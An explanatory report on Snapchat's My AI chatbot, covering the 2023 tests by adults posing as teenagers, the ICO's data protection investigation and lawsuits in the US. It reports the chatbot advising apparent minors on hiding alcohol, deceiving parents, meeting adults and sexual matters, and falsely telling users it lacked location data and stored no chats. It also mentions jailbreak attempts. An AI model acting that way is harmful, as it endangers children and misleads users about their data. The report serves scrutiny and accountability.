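# Snapchat's My AI and the debate over AI chatbots for minors

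## What is My AI, and what did the first tests with teenage personas show?

Snapchat is a messaging app from Snap, best known for photos and chats that disappear after viewing. My AI is a chatbot that Snap added to the app in 2023, using GPT models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It appears in a user's list of conversations with a name and a profile, like a friend. The minimum age for an account is 13, and almost 60 percent of American teenagers used Snapchat when US Senator Michael Bennet (2023) wrote to Snap about the chatbot. By then, two adults posing as teenagers had gotten advice from My AI on hiding alcohol and on sex with a grown man. Campaigners and state lawyers still cite those conversations.

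Much of what the public knows about how My AI works comes from the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which followed an investigation of the launch by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released My AI to paying Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February. Its launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), called the chatbot experimental and warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything". The post told users not to share secrets with the chatbot or rely on it for advice, and added "sorry in advance!" Snap released My AI to all other users on 19 April (Alexandra Sternlicht, *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*, 2023).

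My AI's paid trial in the UK reached a younger audience than Snapchat as a whole. According to figures Snap gave the ICO, about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April 2023 were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5% for Snapchat overall in May 2024. After the chatbot opened to everyone, teenagers made up about 13% of its UK users for the month of April.

My AI appeared at the top of the chat list for those new users, and Social Media Today noted that people who did not pay had no setting to remove it. Dexerto's *How to delete My AI on Snapchat* quoted Snap's help text, which listed unpinning or removing the chatbot among the benefits of Snapchat+.

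### What happens to a message

The ICO used Snap's letters and legal submissions from 2023 and 2024 to work out how My AI responds to a question such as where to find the best Mexican food in town, which is Snap's own example. Its account therefore describes the system after Snap's first round of fixes.

Snap sends the question to OpenAI with a run of earlier messages so that the model can follow the conversation (the ICO redacted the number of messages). It also sends the age signal, which indicates whether the user is under 18, based on the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap has inferred. If the user has let Snapchat see the phone's location, Snap adds the city. It also includes its own written rules on how My AI should respond.

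OpenAI's model generates a reply from all of this text together. The age signal is only one part of that text, so including it makes a suitable answer for a 14-year-old more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

The reply then goes back to Snap, which checks it against a list of terms and shows the user an error message instead if it finds a match. Users who ask about certain subjects, the names of which the ICO also blacked out, get vetted information and self-help resources. Snap uses separate moderation models to scan pictures that users send, and gives a generic response if it detects prohibited content.

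A filter that relies on a list of terms can catch a slur or an explicit word, but it may miss bad advice given in polite language.

When Snap's software detects that a user may want to buy something, Snap sends Microsoft the question, the age signal, a user ID and some other data. Microsoft then generates an advertisement inside My AI's answer. Microsoft Advertising said in 2023 that it would not serve these "Sponsored Links" to users under 18.

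The arrangement also helps explain a contradiction that alarmed users in April 2023. When asked whether it knew where they were, My AI would say that it had no access to their location, and then name the nearest McDonald's. Fortune (2023) got similar results. The model had probably received the user's city along with the question. My AI generates statements about its data access the same way it generates the rest of its output, and users had no good reason to trust them.

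### The tests of March 2023

Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the harms of consumer technology, opened an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris (2023) published the results on Twitter on 10 March in *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children*. When the girl said she had met a 31-year-old man, My AI replied "That's great news!", according to Dazed. It then suggested how she could lie to her parents about a trip with him. When she asked about having sex for the first time, it suggested candles or music to set the mood. It also recommended safe sex, which Harris's summary left out.

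Harris posted another conversation in the same thread, about a child with a bruise who was expecting a visit from child protection officers. My AI explained how to cover the bruise and how to change the subject if anyone asked about a secret the child's father wanted kept. Harris did not give this persona's age.

Later accounts disagree about the age of Raskin's persona. Bennet wrote 13. West Virginia's attorney general, who sued Snap in November 2026, wrote 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). Harris's thread supports both figures. Raskin signed up as a 13-year-old, but the girl he played planned to lose her virginity on her thirteenth birthday, so she was 12 at the time of the chat. Raskin could not have signed up as a 12-year-old, because Snapchat blocks registration for anyone who enters an age under 13, as Snap's chief executive,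 Evan Spiegel (2024), told the US Senate.

Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post ran the other test and published it on 14 March. Fowler posed as a 15-year-old boy planning a party, and My AI told him how to mask the smell of alcohol and marijuana, according to The Irish Times' *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot* (2023). When the boy then said his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, My AI suggested moving the app to a device they did not know about, according to Bennet. It also wrote a school essay for him. Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet* adds that My AI warned him that what he was doing might be illegal.

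Tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. One bad answer to a 15-year-old is enough to refute any assurance that the safeguards prevent such answers, and Raskin and Fowler got several within weeks of the launch. However, they steered towards subjects where they expected trouble and then published what they found. The same question may also get a different answer on the next attempt, because these models vary their output. And an adult's idea of what a 13-year-old would type may be wrong.

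Evidence from real teenagers is much thinner. The OECD's incident database has an entry, *Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses as Adult, Suggests Meeting 13-Year-Old Girl* (2023), based on press reports from that September. They covered one parent's complaint that My AI had pretended to be a 25-year-old man and asked the child to meet. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, West Virginia's complaint describes what looks like the same conversation as one of several "reported tests", although the headline of the OECD entry refers to a real child.

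### Snap's answer, and its error rate

Snap responded on 4 April 2023, two weeks before it gave My AI to everybody. In *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*, it wrote that it had learned about potential misuse largely from "people trying to trick the chatbot". That fairly describes some testing, such as when reporters at Vice tried a well-known prompt meant to make ChatGPT ignore its rules. It fits Fowler's test less well, because a 15-year-old who wants to hide the smell of alcohol before his parents come home would ask more or less what Fowler asked.

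The main fix was that My AI would now take account of the user's date of birth, even if the user never mentioned an age in the chat. This closed a real gap, though perhaps not the one the tests had exposed, since Fowler had told My AI that he was 15 and it gave the advice anyway.

Snap also added OpenAI's moderation technology, which it would use to judge how serious a harmful exchange was and to suspend people who misused the chatbot. It promised to update Family Center, its set of parental controls, so that parents could see whether their teenager was talking to My AI and how often. Both parent and teenager had to opt in. WSVN reported that a later update let parents switch off My AI's replies, so that a teenager who wrote to it would get only a note that it was disabled.

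Snap reported that it had reviewed My AI's output and found 0.01% of responses "non-conforming". It counted any text with sexually explicit terms or references to violence, illicit drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other categories. The most common cases included My AI repeating a user's inappropriate words.

One in 10,000 sounds tiny, but My AI handles a great many messages. Microsoft, using Snap's internal data, reported that by 11 June 2023 more than 150 million people had sent it over 10 billion. If each message got one reply, and one reply in 10,000 broke the rules, then

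10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000

or about a million rule-breaking replies in the product's first three and a half months. Spread evenly, that would be one for every 150 users.

That estimate of one million is too uncertain to count as a finding. Snap measured the rate among paying subscribers before the general release, but the 10 billion messages include those sent by the much larger public afterwards, when some safeguards had changed. Snap did not say how many replies it had reviewed. Neither figure is broken down by age, so it is unclear how many of the million would have gone to minors.

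The larger problem is that Snap's definition concerns language, and harmful advice need not contain any forbidden language. Fowler's marijuana answer might well count, since it refers to drugs, but the answers about candles and the hidden phone probably would not. A harmless reply that repeated a swear word could also count. So the true number of harmful answers could be well above or well below a million.

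The average may also be a poor guide to the danger for teenagers at risk. If one in every 10,000 replies broke the rules at random, a tester who sent 100 messages would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Raskin and Fowler each found several bad answers. Either those answers fell outside Snap's definition, or failures cluster in conversations about sex, drugs and deceiving parents. By Snap's account, most people were asking about films, sports, games, pets and maths. Their chats lower the average, which may therefore understate how often My AI fails a teenager who asks about an older boyfriend.

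My AI's failures continued after Snap announced its changes. Between 19 and 29 April, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2023), a US campaign group, chatted with it from the fake account of a girl aged 15 or 16 (the group first gave her age as 14, then corrected it). My AI told the girl that only she could decide when to have sex, though she had said her parents thought she was too young. The group found this outrageous, but it is close to what many sex educators would say about consent. The group's other example is more telling, because My AI explained how to open a second account and added that her parents were unlikely to find out, while also encouraging her not to keep secrets from them.

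Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, reports similar results in its current, undated assessment, *My AI*. It says its reviewers, using accounts that modelled underage users, could "easily recreate" the earlier kinds of answer on sexual intimacy and hiding alcohol. Like the 2023 tests, these results show that failures remain possible but don't show how often they happen.

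### What the advocates object to

Bad answers are only part of the case against My AI. Some of the critics' objections would stand even if every reply were sensible.

Senator Bennet objected to the release itself. In a letter of 21 March 2023 to the heads of Snap, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, he accused Snap of rushing to enrol American children "in its social experiment". He asked each company to say by 28 April whether it had assessed the potential harms to younger users before release. Snap opened My AI to everyone nine days before that deadline. Harris had made a similar complaint ("Our kids are not a test lab") and doubted that fixes could ever be enough, since no company can screen every conversation a 13-year-old might have. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation wanted My AI closed to minors entirely.

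Snap said it had "started slowly", with subscribers only, and used what it learned to make the chatbot safer. This limited how many people used the early version, but the UK figures show that they included minors. The ICO investigated whether Snap had properly weighed the risks to minors beforehand.

Common Sense Media's deeper worry is that My AI presents itself as a virtual friend, with a profile like any other user's. Unlike a real friend, it is always available and quick to agree, and the reviewers fear that young users will come to prefer it to people. SOMI, a Dutch non-profit that organises mass claims and has challenged Snap over its practices, addressed the same theme in *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* in October 2026. SOMI argues that a warning label cannot solve this problem, because a 13-year-old who trusts the chatbot is in a poor position to judge its answers.

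The evidence for this is mostly indirect, as SOMI acknowledges. It cites a Dutch survey in which 23% of AI users sometimes told a chatbot more than they told the person closest to them, but nobody in the survey was under 16. It also cites the Dutch data protection authority's tests of nine friendship and mental-health apps, but concedes that they do not establish the same risks in My AI. Snap says that it uses icons, symbols and labels to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and its April 2023 post stated that My AI is "not a real friend". These disclosures address deception, but they do less for a child who knows that My AI is software and gets attached to it anyway.

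The National Center on Sexual Exploitation complained that Snap had added My AI to everyone's accounts without consent, and Common Sense Media objects that opting out requires a paid subscription. That requirement may have changed. Social Media Today reported that Snap was testing whether to hide the chatbot from people who never use it, and Fone.tips' *How to Remove My AI From Snapchat*, a 2026 guide, states that free accounts can now unpin it or clear it from the chat list. The guide is a weak source and contradicts Common Sense Media, so the safest statement is that removal required payment in 2023 and may not any more. Parents who use Family Center can stop the replies without paying.

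The last complaint is that Snap keeps conversations with My AI until the user deletes them and may use them to personalise advertising. Messages between friends on Snapchat, by contrast, disappear. Both Common Sense Media and SOMI object because children may confide in the chatbot without understanding where the information goes. Snap's answer is a notice on first use that mentions the advertising. But the chatbot could undermine that notice, because when Vice asked My AI whether it stored conversations, it replied that it did not.

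Microsoft's promise not to show Sponsored Links to under-18s covers only advertisements inside the chat. According to the ICO, Snap also extracts keywords from My AI conversations to help it choose advertisements elsewhere in the app.

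## Did Snap assess the risks to children before launch?

Snap wrote a risk assessment for My AI dated 24 February 2023, three days before it released the chatbot to paying subscribers. Snap and the ICO later disagreed over whether the assessment was good enough, and whether Snap's ratings in it meant the company should have consulted the regulator first.

### What the law requires

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) is the country's main data protection law. Under Article 35, a company that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35(7) lists four things that a DPIA must contain:

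- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the company plans to take against those risks

The ICO interprets "rights and freedoms" broadly, to include the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights as well as privacy. A chatbot's DPIA should therefore assess the risk of harmful advice to a child as well as the risk of the child's messages leaking.

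Article 36 also requires a company to consult the regulator before starting if the DPIA shows a high risk that the company has not mitigated. In the My AI case, this duty depended on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. If safeguards reduce a high risk to medium, the company can go ahead without consulting.

### From the first version to the hearing

Snap had gone from idea to launch in less than two months. On 17 March 2023, a week after Harris published the test with the 13-year-old's account, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. It wrote a second version of the DPIA on 13 April and opened the chatbot to everyone on 19 April, the day before the meeting.

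The ICO then asked informally to see the DPIA. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered to answer eight general questions about generative AI that the ICO had published on its blog. On 19 May the ICO served an information notice, which is a formal demand. Snap's third version has the same date, and its fourth is dated 26 May, the day Snap handed it over. Snap had blacked out parts of the earlier versions, so the ICO did not have unredacted copies of all four until 5 June.

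The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It provisionally found that Snap had broken both articles. It proposed to bar Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a DPIA that the ICO accepted. Snap would have had to withdraw the chatbot from the UK until then. In the ICO's announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, spoke of "a worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users. In the same announcement, the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law.

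According to the same announcement, Snapchat as a whole had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023. That figure is often mistaken for the number of My AI users, which the ICO said only was "several million".

Snap sent written arguments on 3 November and a fifth DPIA on 22 November, then put its case at a hearing on 14 December.

### The rating for teenagers

The accusation that Snap should have consulted the regulator rested on how the company had rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17. In all four early versions, Snap wrote that My AI's general risks would be "compounded" for this group. It rated the likelihood of harm "probable", the severity "significant" and the overall risk "high". After listing its safeguards, it still rated the residual risk "high" and marked it "accepted".

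Read literally, this meant that Snap launched My AI knowing its safeguards had not reduced the danger to teenagers. In that case, Article 36 would have required Snap to consult the ICO before launching, which it had not done.

Snap replied that the last rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a witness statement that Snap had decided, in a series of meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023, that its safeguards dealt with every high risk, including those to children. According to the executive, the rating for teenagers should have been "medium", and the mistake passed into the later versions "without anyone in the team noticing".

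The ICO accepted this explanation, but with reservations. It noted "some inconsistency" in what Snap had told it about the DPIA process and the error, and pointed out that Snap had repeated such an important error four times in a process it called "careful, thorough and rigorous". In its brief published reasons, the ICO said it had considered Snap's arguments and the witness statement, which carried a formal declaration of truth. It cited no minutes or other record from the February meetings. Because the corrected rating was "medium", Snap had no duty to consult and so had not broken Article 36.

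A copying error is plausible. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman says such mistakes are hard to avoid when a large organisation completes many DPIAs, and suggests an automatic check on any that record a high residual risk. But if the rating was wrong, Snap produced four versions of the document without anyone correcting the statement that a high risk to children remained.

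It is also hard to see from the early versions how Snap reached "medium". The ICO provisionally found that the first two versions listed no safeguards specific to children. Snap had announced on 4 April that My AI would take account of users' dates of birth, but the version it wrote nine days later apparently did not list this as a protection for teenagers. Snap told the ICO that its detailed risk assessments were in internal documents listed in the DPIAs.

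The high share of teenagers in the paid trial was not just a matter of who subscribed. Teenagers made up about 25.5% of Snapchat+'s daily UK subscribers in March 2023, but 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users before the general release. If those figures describe roughly the same pool of people, then

(35.5 ÷ 25.5) ÷ (64.5 ÷ 74.5) ≈ 1.6

so a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use My AI on a given day. The drop to about 13% in April does not mean that fewer teenagers were using the chatbot. That figure counts monthly rather than daily users, and the total had grown enormously.

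None of these figures appeared in the early DPIAs. The fourth version said only that Snap's data science team had the latest numbers.

### What changed in the fifth version

The ICO called the early risk assessments "cursory". They were tables of one-word ratings with no explanation of how Snap had arrived at them. The fifth version gave reasons for seven risks:

- My AI might give biased, harmful or misleading answers.
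- Users might reveal sensitive information, such as details of their health or sexuality.
- Someone might gain unauthorised access to the conversations.
- Teenagers might overshare or rely too heavily on My AI, including for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely.
- People who could not remove My AI from their chat list might think it was using their data even if they never wrote to it.
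- A user's approximate location, combined with the content of the chats, might help to identify them.
- Users might share information about other people who had not chosen to use My AI.

The risk to teenagers is close to what Common Sense Media fears from a chatbot presented as a friend. An internal Snap document from April 2023 described My AI as an "AI best friend".

For each risk, Snap now explained its ratings and what difference its safeguards made. It also described other measures it had considered and why it had rejected them. A separate part on users aged 13 to 17 went through all 15 standards of the ICO's code for online services that children are likely to use.

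The ratings themselves changed less than the reasoning, as some examples from the ICO's decision show:

| Risk | DPIA version | Likelihood | Severity | Risk before safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My AI's general risks are greater for teenagers | First to fourth | Probable | Significant | High | High (Snap: should have read "medium") |
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Fifth | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
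| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Fifth | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Fifth | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
| Users of any age reveal sensitive data | Fifth | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

The table also shows why the ICO wanted explanations. "Probable" and "significant" make a high risk in some rows but a medium risk in the last, and the ratings alone don't explain the difference. Perhaps "probable" in the last row refers to users revealing the data, which does no harm unless someone misuses it.

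The fifth version also listed safeguards specific to children, including the age signal, the Family Center feature, controls on homework, and a notice on first use that told teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Snap wrote that My AI would refuse to write essays, although it had earlier written one for Fowler's 15-year-old.

The ICO assessed these measures from Snap's documents and arguments, and its decision reports no tests of My AI's answers. It did compare the documents with the product on one point, a notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap's first three DPIAs relied on that notice, but between May and December 2023 Snap left the instruction out of it and kept it only on a support page. Snap did not explain why, and there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. Snap revised the notice in December, after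 the ICO objected, and Boardman reports that the warning came back.

### What the ICO decided

On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's DPIA complied with Article 35 as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after launch, and that Snap had not broken Article 36. It therefore had no grounds for an enforcement notice, and it did not fine Snap.

The ICO judged whether Snap had properly considered the right questions, and it did not endorse the answers. For example, it had wanted Snap to consider whether people would share more with a chatbot than with a search engine. Snap concluded that users would "if anything" be "more tentative" with My AI, though it also listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk. It was enough for the ICO that Snap had considered the question and written down its reasoning, and it took no position on whether the conclusion was reasonable.

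The ICO also left open whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data, whether it was keeping conversations too long, and whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned in *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI* that the decision was not an "unequivocal 'all clear'".

The ICO had provisionally found in October that Snap had no adequate DPIA when it released My AI. In its final decision, it described the weaknesses of the early versions of the DPIA but, more surprisingly, did not rule on whether they had broken the law. An enforcement notice orders a company to put something right, and by then Snap had produced the assessment the ICO wanted. Boardman points out that fines and reprimands, unlike enforcement notices, can punish past failures. The ICO did not explain in its decision why it had used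 neither.

Snap assessed the risks to children before launch, but only briefly and without giving reasons. Whether that was lawful at the time remains undecided.

The ICO published its final decision on 19 June 2024, according to its *Other decisions* (2024), and the decision does not require Snap to file regular compliance reports. A January 2026 update to Werner's *UK’s ICO Issues Notice Against Snapchat’s AI Chatbot* (2023) wrongly dates the decision to July 2025 and states that Snap must file such reports. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO did promise to keep monitoring My AI.

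The ICO appears to have taken no public action on My AI since then, and its later dealings with Snap have been about other parts of the app. The ICO's *Children’s Code Strategy progress update* (2025) describes talks about children's location data and Snapchat's map. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) complained that Snapchat and five other platforms had made too little progress on keeping out children below their minimum age, and said it was considering investigations and sanctions. By August it had secured commitments from Snapchat to tighten its age checks, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026).

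Better age checks could still make a difference to My AI, because the age signal it receives is only as accurate as Snap's information about the user's age. If a 12-year-old claims to be 20 and Snap's software does not detect the false age, My AI receives the signal for an adult.

### Does a late assessment defeat the purpose?

In Dowden's view, Snap's "proactive and constructive engagement" led to better protection for users without the need for sanctions. The ICO also credited Snap with putting "considerable time and effort" into the fifth DPIA. That version was clearly better than the earlier ones. In February 2024, Snap told the ICO that parents could switch My AI off for their teenager.

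"Proactive" is a generous word for a company that withheld its DPIA until it received a formal demand. Not every safeguard in the fifth version resulted from the investigation, since Snap had announced the use of birth dates and the Family Center feature in April 2023, before the investigation began. The ICO certainly got a better risk assessment and a better notice. It is much less clear that the investigation made My AI's answers to teenagers safer, especially since Common Sense Media's reviewers report that they could still get the earlier kinds of bad advice.

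The less favourable reading is that a duty to assess risks before launch achieves little if a company can meet it afterwards. A DPIA is meant to come first so that the company can change or drop its plans before anyone is exposed, and Snap's fifth version came too late for that. My AI stayed available throughout the investigation, and the teenagers who used it in those nine months did so under assessments that the regulator had provisionally found inadequate. Another company could conclude that it is safe to launch quickly and improve its assessment if the regulator asks.

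That would be a risky conclusion, because the ICO has since punished companies for failing to assess risks in time. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million, partly because the company had no DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026). The ICO imposed the fine even though Reddit later produced one. The ICO (2026) also fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 that month, again partly over a missing or inadequate DPIA.

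Neither case closely matches Snap's. Both companies had also used the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis, and Reddit had no assessment focused on children, whereas Snap had a poor one. Reddit has appealed. But the fines show that the ICO can treat a late assessment as an offence in itself, though it chose not to with My AI.

The ICO called the My AI investigation "a warning shot for industry", and it got involved earlier in at least one recent launch. When Meta released its Muse AI product in the UK in November 2026, the ICO had already spoken to the company about its legal duties, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta also agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme, but the scheme is voluntary, and the statement does not mention children or a DPIA.

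## What do US authorities allege, and what has been decided?

The ICO examined whether Snap had thought through the risks of My AI. American authorities have relied mainly on consumer protection law, so their cases depend more on what Snap told the public about the chatbot and what it knew at launch.

### The FTC's unpublished complaint

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about Snap's release of My AI and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users" (FTC, 2025).

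The FTC's inquiry into My AI grew out of a check on whether Snap had complied with a 2014 settlement. Snap, then called Snapchat, Inc., had settled FTC charges that it misled users, partly by promising that their messages would disappear for good. After the My AI inquiry, the FTC found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to. That finding is enough for a complaint, but it doesn't establish that Snap broke the law.

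The FTC doesn't normally announce referrals, but said it made an exception in the public interest. It didn't publish the complaint, so the public learned that the agency was accusing Snap of putting young users at risk, but not which conversations, statements or decisions the accusation was about.

Two commissioners opposed the referral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, skipped a closed meeting he called "farcical". In his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), he wrote that the complaint misapplied the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He said he couldn't give a detailed analysis while the complaint was confidential, so his objection is as hard to assess as the complaint. He promised a detailed analysis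 if the Justice Department filed the complaint.

Snap told the Los Angeles Times that the complaint ignored its "rigorous safety and privacy processes", contained inaccuracies and did not identify "any tangible harm". Snap also objected that a divided FTC had acted "on the last day of this administration", although the administration had four days left.

The referral did not start a lawsuit. Ferguson noted that either the Justice Department or the FTC can file such a complaint in court. The FTC had approved the complaint, but Donald Trump had already chosen Ferguson, who had sharply criticized it in public, to lead the agency.

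In September 2025 the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, ordered Snap and six other companies with chatbots to provide information about how they protect children and teenagers. The FTC uses such orders to gather facts, not to accuse companies of breaking the law. The orders suggest that Ferguson objected to the legal theory of the Snap complaint, not to federal scrutiny of chatbots that children use.

### How poor testing becomes a legal claim

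The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices but has no specific rule on how long a company must test a chatbot. A company acts deceptively if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

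Poor testing can support a claim of either deception or unfairness. If a company says its chatbot is safe for teenagers when its own staff have warned otherwise, the statement may be deceptive. Even if the company says nothing about safety, it may be unfair to release a product it knows is risky to children, who can't easily protect themselves.

Utah's main statute prohibits "deceptive" and "unconscionable" practices, and the state has invoked both prohibitions in its claims about My AI.

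### Utah's lawsuit

Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. The lawsuit is mostly about issues other than My AI, including disappearing messages, drug sales and sexual extortion on Snapchat, although the Utah Department of Commerce put "experimental AI technology" in the headline of its announcement. The main account of My AI takes up 48 of the 281 numbered paragraphs in the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*.

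In its unconscionability claim, Utah alleges that Snap knew the risks of My AI but released it "without adequate testing and safeguards" to increase use of the app and Snap's profits. Utah first published the complaint with most of the internal evidence for this claim blacked out. Snap's lawyers later agreed to make most of it public, and the fuller version came out in July 2025.

In that version, Utah alleges that Snap tested My AI "for an unusually short time" and that some senior engineering managers called the decision to launch quickly "reckless", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025). It also alleges that, even before the press reported on the chatbot's answers, employees doubted that Snap could manage the technology responsibly. Utah calls the Snapchat+ subscribers who got My AI first, including tens of thousands in the state, unknowing "guinea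 pigs".

The word "reckless" is damaging to Snap if the context supports it, because people inside the company who knew the product used it about the decision the state is challenging. But the public has seen the word only in a quotation the state selected, and a manager might call a launch reckless for reasons that have little to do with children.

In a press release reproduced in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout*, the state presents as a new revelation that employees warned My AI "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap had already used the same words in its public launch post. They help Utah show that Snap knew about the problem, but they also help Snap argue that it didn't hide it.

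The deception claim depends largely on Snap's 2024 statement to the US Senate that it "programmed My AI to abide by our Community Guidelines". Snap added that it had programmed the chatbot to consider the user's age group. Utah alleges that this was false because Snap knew My AI's answers often broke those guidelines. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, the complaint also alleges that Snap "was not monitoring My AI conversations for violations".

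Snap could reply that the sentence is literally true, since it sends the model written rules and an age signal with each question. But a parent would probably read the sentence as a promise about the answers, and a court may have to decide which reading counts. The date of the remark about monitoring also matters, because Snap announced new moderation in April 2023.

#### The state's own tests

Utah did more than repeat the tests by Raskin and Fowler (it attributes both to The Washington Post). The Utah Division of Consumer Protection ran its own, using accounts that posed as minors:

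- A tester told My AI that the user was 12, below Snapchat's minimum age, and mentioned a secret. My AI asked to hear it. When the tester changed the age to eight, it asked what the child liked to do for fun.
- My AI advised a 15-year-old girl on flirting with her adult Spanish teacher and suggested asking him to meet her outside school. When the tester asked how to push the boundaries, it wrote a sexually suggestive message for her to send.
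- My AI gave detailed advice on how to conceive to a user with a stated age of 10 and 12.
- It told a 15-year-old's account, "I'm safe to use".
- A tester could get past the first-use safety notice without accepting it, simply by restarting the app.

Utah's tests are the most important new evidence in the lawsuits about My AI's behaviour. The complaint gives a date only for the restart test, which it places in the four months before filing, but the conversation about the teacher is at least as serious as those that Raskin and Fowler published. Utah's tests have the same limits as the earlier ones.

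In the chats with the supposed 12-year-old and eight-year-old, My AI's replies were friendly and contained nothing shocking. These chats matter because Utah's privacy law requires companies to follow federal rules on parental consent when they handle sensitive data about a "known child" under 13. Utah argues that Snap kept collecting data after the user had revealed her age. Snap may answer that telling a chatbot is not the same as telling the company. If a court agrees, Snap would not legally know a child's age even if she had repeatedly told My AI.

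#### Location and data sharing

Ghost Mode is a Snapchat setting that hides a user's location from friends. Utah alleges that My AI can still use it and that Snap doesn't say so in the app. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, the complaint quotes an internal instruction to the chatbot: "if Ghost Mode is on, you still know their location".

The Utah Division of Consumer Protection itself quotes a page on Snap's support website explaining that anyone who shares a location with Snapchat also shares it with My AI, "even in Ghost Mode". The state's press release was therefore wrong to call the practice undisclosed. In its complaint, the state argues more convincingly that a teenager who turns on Ghost Mode sees only a message about friends and is unlikely to look for a support page.

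The privacy law treats "specific geolocation data" as sensitive, but Snap told the ICO that it sends the model the user's city. Utah may therefore also have to show that Snap collects a more precise location through My AI. Snap's lawyers add that location sharing is off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

Utah makes a similar claim about OpenAI and Microsoft. Snap stated in its privacy policy that it did not share private communications with service providers, yet My AI cannot answer without sending the conversation to OpenAI. Utah says that Snap named OpenAI only on a support page and left both companies off its list of service providers. Snap and Microsoft had publicly announced their advertising partnership in 2023, though a 14-year-old may not have known about it.

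The complaint also helps settle the earlier confusion about removing My AI. It acknowledges that users can now unpin the chatbot or clear the conversation, but says they can't remove it from the app.

Utah wants a jury trial, an order to stop the practices, a share of Snap's revenue from the state, and both damages and penalties "well in excess of $300,000".

### West Virginia's lawsuit

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Snap on 5 November 2026, mainly over sextortion, in which someone obtains intimate images and threatens to publish them. The suit came almost a year after the death of Bryce Tate, a 15-year-old victim (McElhinny, 2026, *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths*). The state says that Tate and a 12-year-old girl who died in 2018 were contacted on Snapchat by people who exploited them, but it does not blame My AI in either account.

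The chatbot is a smaller part of the complaint. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the attorney general's announcement, the state accuses Snap of rushing My AI to minors after brief testing. The state says thousands of teenagers were among the subscribers in the first release, which Snap described as a way to "test new features at scale".

Most of the other claims about My AI repeat results from the 2023 tests or Utah's allegations about location and data sharing. The one notable addition is the allegation that My AI claimed to be a 25-year-old man, which appears to come from the September 2023 press reports. Bot Mutiny mentions no tests by West Virginia itself.

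A second state, West Virginia, has made the same allegation, which adds to the legal pressure on Snap but isn't further evidence that the allegation is true. The state is asking for civil penalties and court-ordered safety changes.

### Free speech and Section 230

Snap says it has improved My AI since 2023 and continues to monitor it, according to News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025). It also points to its parental controls. Its main legal defences would block claims even if the allegations were true.

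Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) sets out both defences, the first of which is free speech. In 2024 a federal court temporarily blocked a Utah law that required social media companies to check users' ages, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Snap argues that Utah is trying to get the same age checks through a lawsuit instead. It also says that strict checks would deter adults from viewing speech they have a right to see.

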